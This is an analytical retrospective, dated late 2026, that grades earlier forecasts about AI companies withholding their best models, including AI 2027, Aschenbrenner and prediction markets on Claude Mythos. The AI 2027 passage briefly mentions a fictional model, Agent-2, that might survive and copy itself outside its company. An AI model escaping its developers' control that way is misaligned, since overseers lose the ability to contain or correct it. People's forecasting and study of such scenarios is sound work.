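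This prediction came true within three months. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out the model's size and the data and computing power used to train it. Outsiders still have to guess how much computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5. But access to models widened even as companies disclosed less about how they built them. In 2022 Google announced two large language models, LaMDA and PaLM, and put neither on general sale. By November 2026 anyone could pay to use its best announced model.

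Cottier also expected some developers to keep releasing open models for at least five years, partly in reaction to the others' secrecy. Four years later some still do, although Meta, which seemed likely to be one of them in 2022, has pulled back, and Chinese companies release most of the open models.

The most direct prediction of withholding was a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site, responding to *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026*, a list of guesses dated 6 October 2023. The commenter expected that within three years the top companies would generally not release their best models, and guessed that the turning point would come in late 2024. The commenter reasoned that once a company could earn more from running its model itself than the run cost, including labour and risk, it would gain nothing by letting anyone else use it.

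Another reader asked why the company wouldn't charge for those runs. If they were valuable to the company, they would be valuable to customers too, so the company would withhold them only if it feared competitors more than losing an enormous market.

The reply identified the flaw in the comment's argument, which compared the value of the company's own use only with the cost of a run, and not with what a customer would pay for it.

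A defence of the prediction in the same thread proved more accurate. It gave two reasons to hold a model back: someone might get around its safeguards, and competitors could train their own models on its answers. Companies and officials did restrict models in 2026 because of misuse, though most of these restrictions lasted only weeks.

The predicted date also looked right for a while. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but didn't sell it until 16 April 2025. In a review of the original list written between those dates, its author named o3 as the best known unreleased model. But the three years ran out in October 2026, and Google put Gemini 4 Argon on general sale that month. OpenAI did have a stronger model in-house by then, the one that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. So the commenter was right if "best" means the strongest model a company has in-house on a given day,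 but wrong to expect withholding as a rule, because companies kept releasing new frontier models.

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start a formal project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2027 or 2028. He also predicted that open-source models would fade as American companies locked down their secrets. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged the first prediction unresolved and the second wrong, since the best open models were then about three to six months behind the best closed ones.

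Some readers thought the verdict of "wrong" was too harsh because the best models were still proprietary. The scorecard's author replied that if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy only delays access to the capability. The author would reconsider the verdict if the lag exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row, and no lag since June has come close to that. The government also hasn't announced an AGI project. The closest publicly known effort is the Genesis Mission, which gets most of its AI from companies.

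### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known story about withholding is a scenario from April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to build the next:

- **Early 2026:** OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous public model.
- **January 2027:** It keeps Agent-2 private, citing the dangers and wanting to concentrate on its own research. A few dozen US officials know what the model can do.
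- **March 2027:** It has Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and keeps that in-house too.
- **July 2027:** The public gets Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. Other companies are by then releasing models nearly as good as OpenBrain's from January.

In AI 2027, the public gets Agent-3 about four months late, and only in a smaller version. Studios still use AI to make polished video games in a month, so the public isn't denied AI game development for long, even in a scenario famous for its secrecy.

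A lag of four to six months would count as moderate by the standard used here, but that label understates the loss. By June 2027, OpenBrain's overall progress is about five times as fast as it would be without AI, so OpenBrain makes about twenty months of ordinary progress in four months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held from April 2025 onward, the events the scenario set in January 2027 would happen around December 2027.

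In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, nine months before Agent-2 is withheld in the AI 2027 scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's original timelines, compared the two in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). It noted that Mythos became good at hacking as a by-product of learning to code, as Agent-1 does in the scenario. But it judged Mythos less capable than Agent-2, which might have been able to survive and copy itself outside the company. Anthropic also announced what it was withholding, published its test results and sold a version with safeguards after 63 days.

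The scenario was therefore right that a company would hold back a model it considered dangerous, but wrong about the date. Its more important claim, that a company will keep its models private once they greatly speed up its own research, is still unresolved. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 expected something similar.

### Forecasts about Mythos

The FutureSearch article also reported an estimate by Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Graham thought competitors could develop similar capabilities in six to eighteen months. Competitors were faster than even the low end of that range. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, which was reportedly comparable, in less than three months, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in less than five.

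Bettors also expected the public to wait longer than it did. In early May, traders on Polymarket, where people bet real money, gave a 21% chance that Anthropic would make Mythos public by 30 June, according to Papermarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?*. Manifold's *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*, a play-money market, covered any model that matched Mythos Preview on three of five programming benchmarks and that anyone in the United States could use without a waitlist. In May, its traders gave a 26% chance that such a model would be available by the end of June and a 37% chance that it would take until November or later.

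Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It scored about 80% on one of the five benchmarks, compared with 77.8% for Mythos Preview, and probably passed enough of the others.

It was less clear whether Anthropic had "released Mythos" that day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, treated Fable 5 as a Mythos model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 itself would remain limited to vetted users and that Anthropic had no clear timeline for widening access. Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* reports that the Polymarket question with that title resolved Yes. But on Kalshi, another betting exchange, the price of a bet on a public release before August fell from 92% to 10% the same day, according to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*

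The same thing happened on 1 September, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1. Hari explains in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (2026) that Kalshi paid people who had bet on the next "Mythos-class" model but not those who had bet on Mythos reaching the public. Someone could correctly predict that the public would get nearly all of a model's abilities and still lose money because the unrestricted version stayed private.

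### Was this the last generation?

In late June 2026, when Fable 5 was offline and GPT-5.6 was limited to about twenty customers, one writer on AI safety thought it plausible that companies would never widely release another generation of models. The writer expected Mythos-level models to reach the public within weeks, and they did. The writer also thought companies would more likely than not keep superhuman AI researchers to themselves until they had built superintelligence.

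The objection, as in 2023, was that companies would need better products to keep their revenue growing. The writer answered that existing models could still reach many more customers, that companies could show private models to investors, and that a government might cover the costs. Companies might also keep improving and distilling the models they already sold, while withholding the largest model from the newest training run.

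At least five newer frontier models then went on general sale between September and November: Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. FutureSearch describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as deploying updates every few weeks. Read plainly, the prediction has failed. But if a "generation" means a new and much larger training run, outsiders can't tell whether it failed, because companies seldom say which of their products share a base model.

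FutureSearch itself predicted in April that companies would increasingly withhold their best models. The autumn releases count against that prediction too, although the unreleased models behind the year's mathematical discoveries support it.

### A forecast in the other direction

Around the beginning of June, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December.

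When that day came, the best open-weight model was about three months behind. Dborin had doubted the headline. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, which had hardly changed. Most of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from fifteen months to one or two.

| Prediction | Made | What had happened by 5 December 2026 | Verdict |
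|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers will publish less (Cottier) | Dec 2022 | They reveal less about their models but sell them more widely | Right about publication |
| Top companies will stop releasing their best models, from about late 2024 (LessWrong comment) | Oct 2023 | New frontier models kept going on sale, with stronger ones in-house | Wrong as a rule |
| Open-source models will fade (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | The best one is about three months behind | Wrong |
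| The US government will start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | June 2024 | No project announced | Open |
| A company will withhold a frontier model in January 2027, and the public will get a smaller one in July (*AI 2027*) | Apr 2025 | Anthropic withheld a less capable model in April 2026, for 63 days | Right in kind, wrong date; the rest is open |
| Competitors will need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos (Graham) | Apr 2026 | OpenAI took under 3 months and Z.ai under 5 | Too slow |
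| 26% chance of a public Mythos-level coding model by the end of June (Manifold) | May 2026 | Fable 5 came out on 9 June | Too pessimistic |
| Open-weight models will draw level around 3 December (Dborin) | June 2026 | They were about three months behind | Wrong, as Dborin suspected |
| The current generation may be the last on wide release | June 2026 | At least five newer frontier models went on sale | Wrong on a plain reading |

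### What the errors have in common

Forecasters usually identified a real pressure but assumed that nothing would counteract it. The 2023 commenter saw that a good model is worth using in-house but overlooked what customers would pay for it. Aschenbrenner saw why companies would guard their secrets but underestimated how well others could manage without them. The writer in June 2026 saw the government stop two companies in two weeks and mistook an emergency for a lasting change. Dborin's line had the opposite bias because it left out the progress that closed models would make outside coding.

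Earlier forecasts often correctly predicted that AI models would be withheld from the public but overstated the extent. Companies keep their newest models to themselves for a while, and governments now have a say in some releases. The forecasters expected permanent withholding, but so far each new model has only been delayed.

Three of the forecasts about Mythos were too slow in the same way, but they shouldn't count as three separate lessons because they all concern one model in one spring. A different decision in Washington could have made all three look sensible.

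Nobody has yet seen what a company does with a model that can replace its own researchers, which is the case that worries people most. The failed predictions of 2023 and 2024 are therefore only weak evidence against *AI 2027*'s account of what comes next. The record is also biased against predictions of withholding, because a public release can quickly prove one wrong, while evidence that a model was kept secret may not emerge for years.

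### Questions that are still open

Several forecasting sites have open questions that bear on withholding, though the available probabilities are months old. On Metaculus, where people make forecasts without betting money, 72 forecasters gave a 10% chance in November 2025 that the US government would have formal veto power over frontier AI deployment before 2028 (Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025)). Officials have since stopped one model with an export order and delayed another with a request. Neither is clearly a formal veto, so the low forecast could prove right without having anticipated these interventions.

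Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* has the same weakness. It resolves Yes if a new law or executive order in 2026 imposes at least one safety requirement, such as a limit on deployment, on private AI developers or deployers. Traders put the chance at 26% in May. The June executive order is voluntary, and the letter that shut down Fable 5 was not an executive order, so the question may well resolve No even though the government took a frontier model off the market that year.

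A government that owned or ran an AI company could withhold its capabilities from the public without having to persuade anyone to give up sales. In November 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover before 2029 at 20%. The question also counts control of a single AI project, and control alone wouldn't mean that the public lost access.

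Kalshi's market on whether Mythos will reach the public also has a year-end deadline. Hari reports that the market's price barely moved when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, because only vetted organisations could use the model.

Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced* may be the most useful question for judging a twelve-month gap. It measures the time between the best open-weight model in 2027 and the first closed model that was equally good. In May 2026 traders expected a delay of 9.3 months, with a 50% chance of more than six months and a 26% chance of more than twelve. The expected delay was well above the recent lag of about three months, but very few people had traded on the question, and only with play money.
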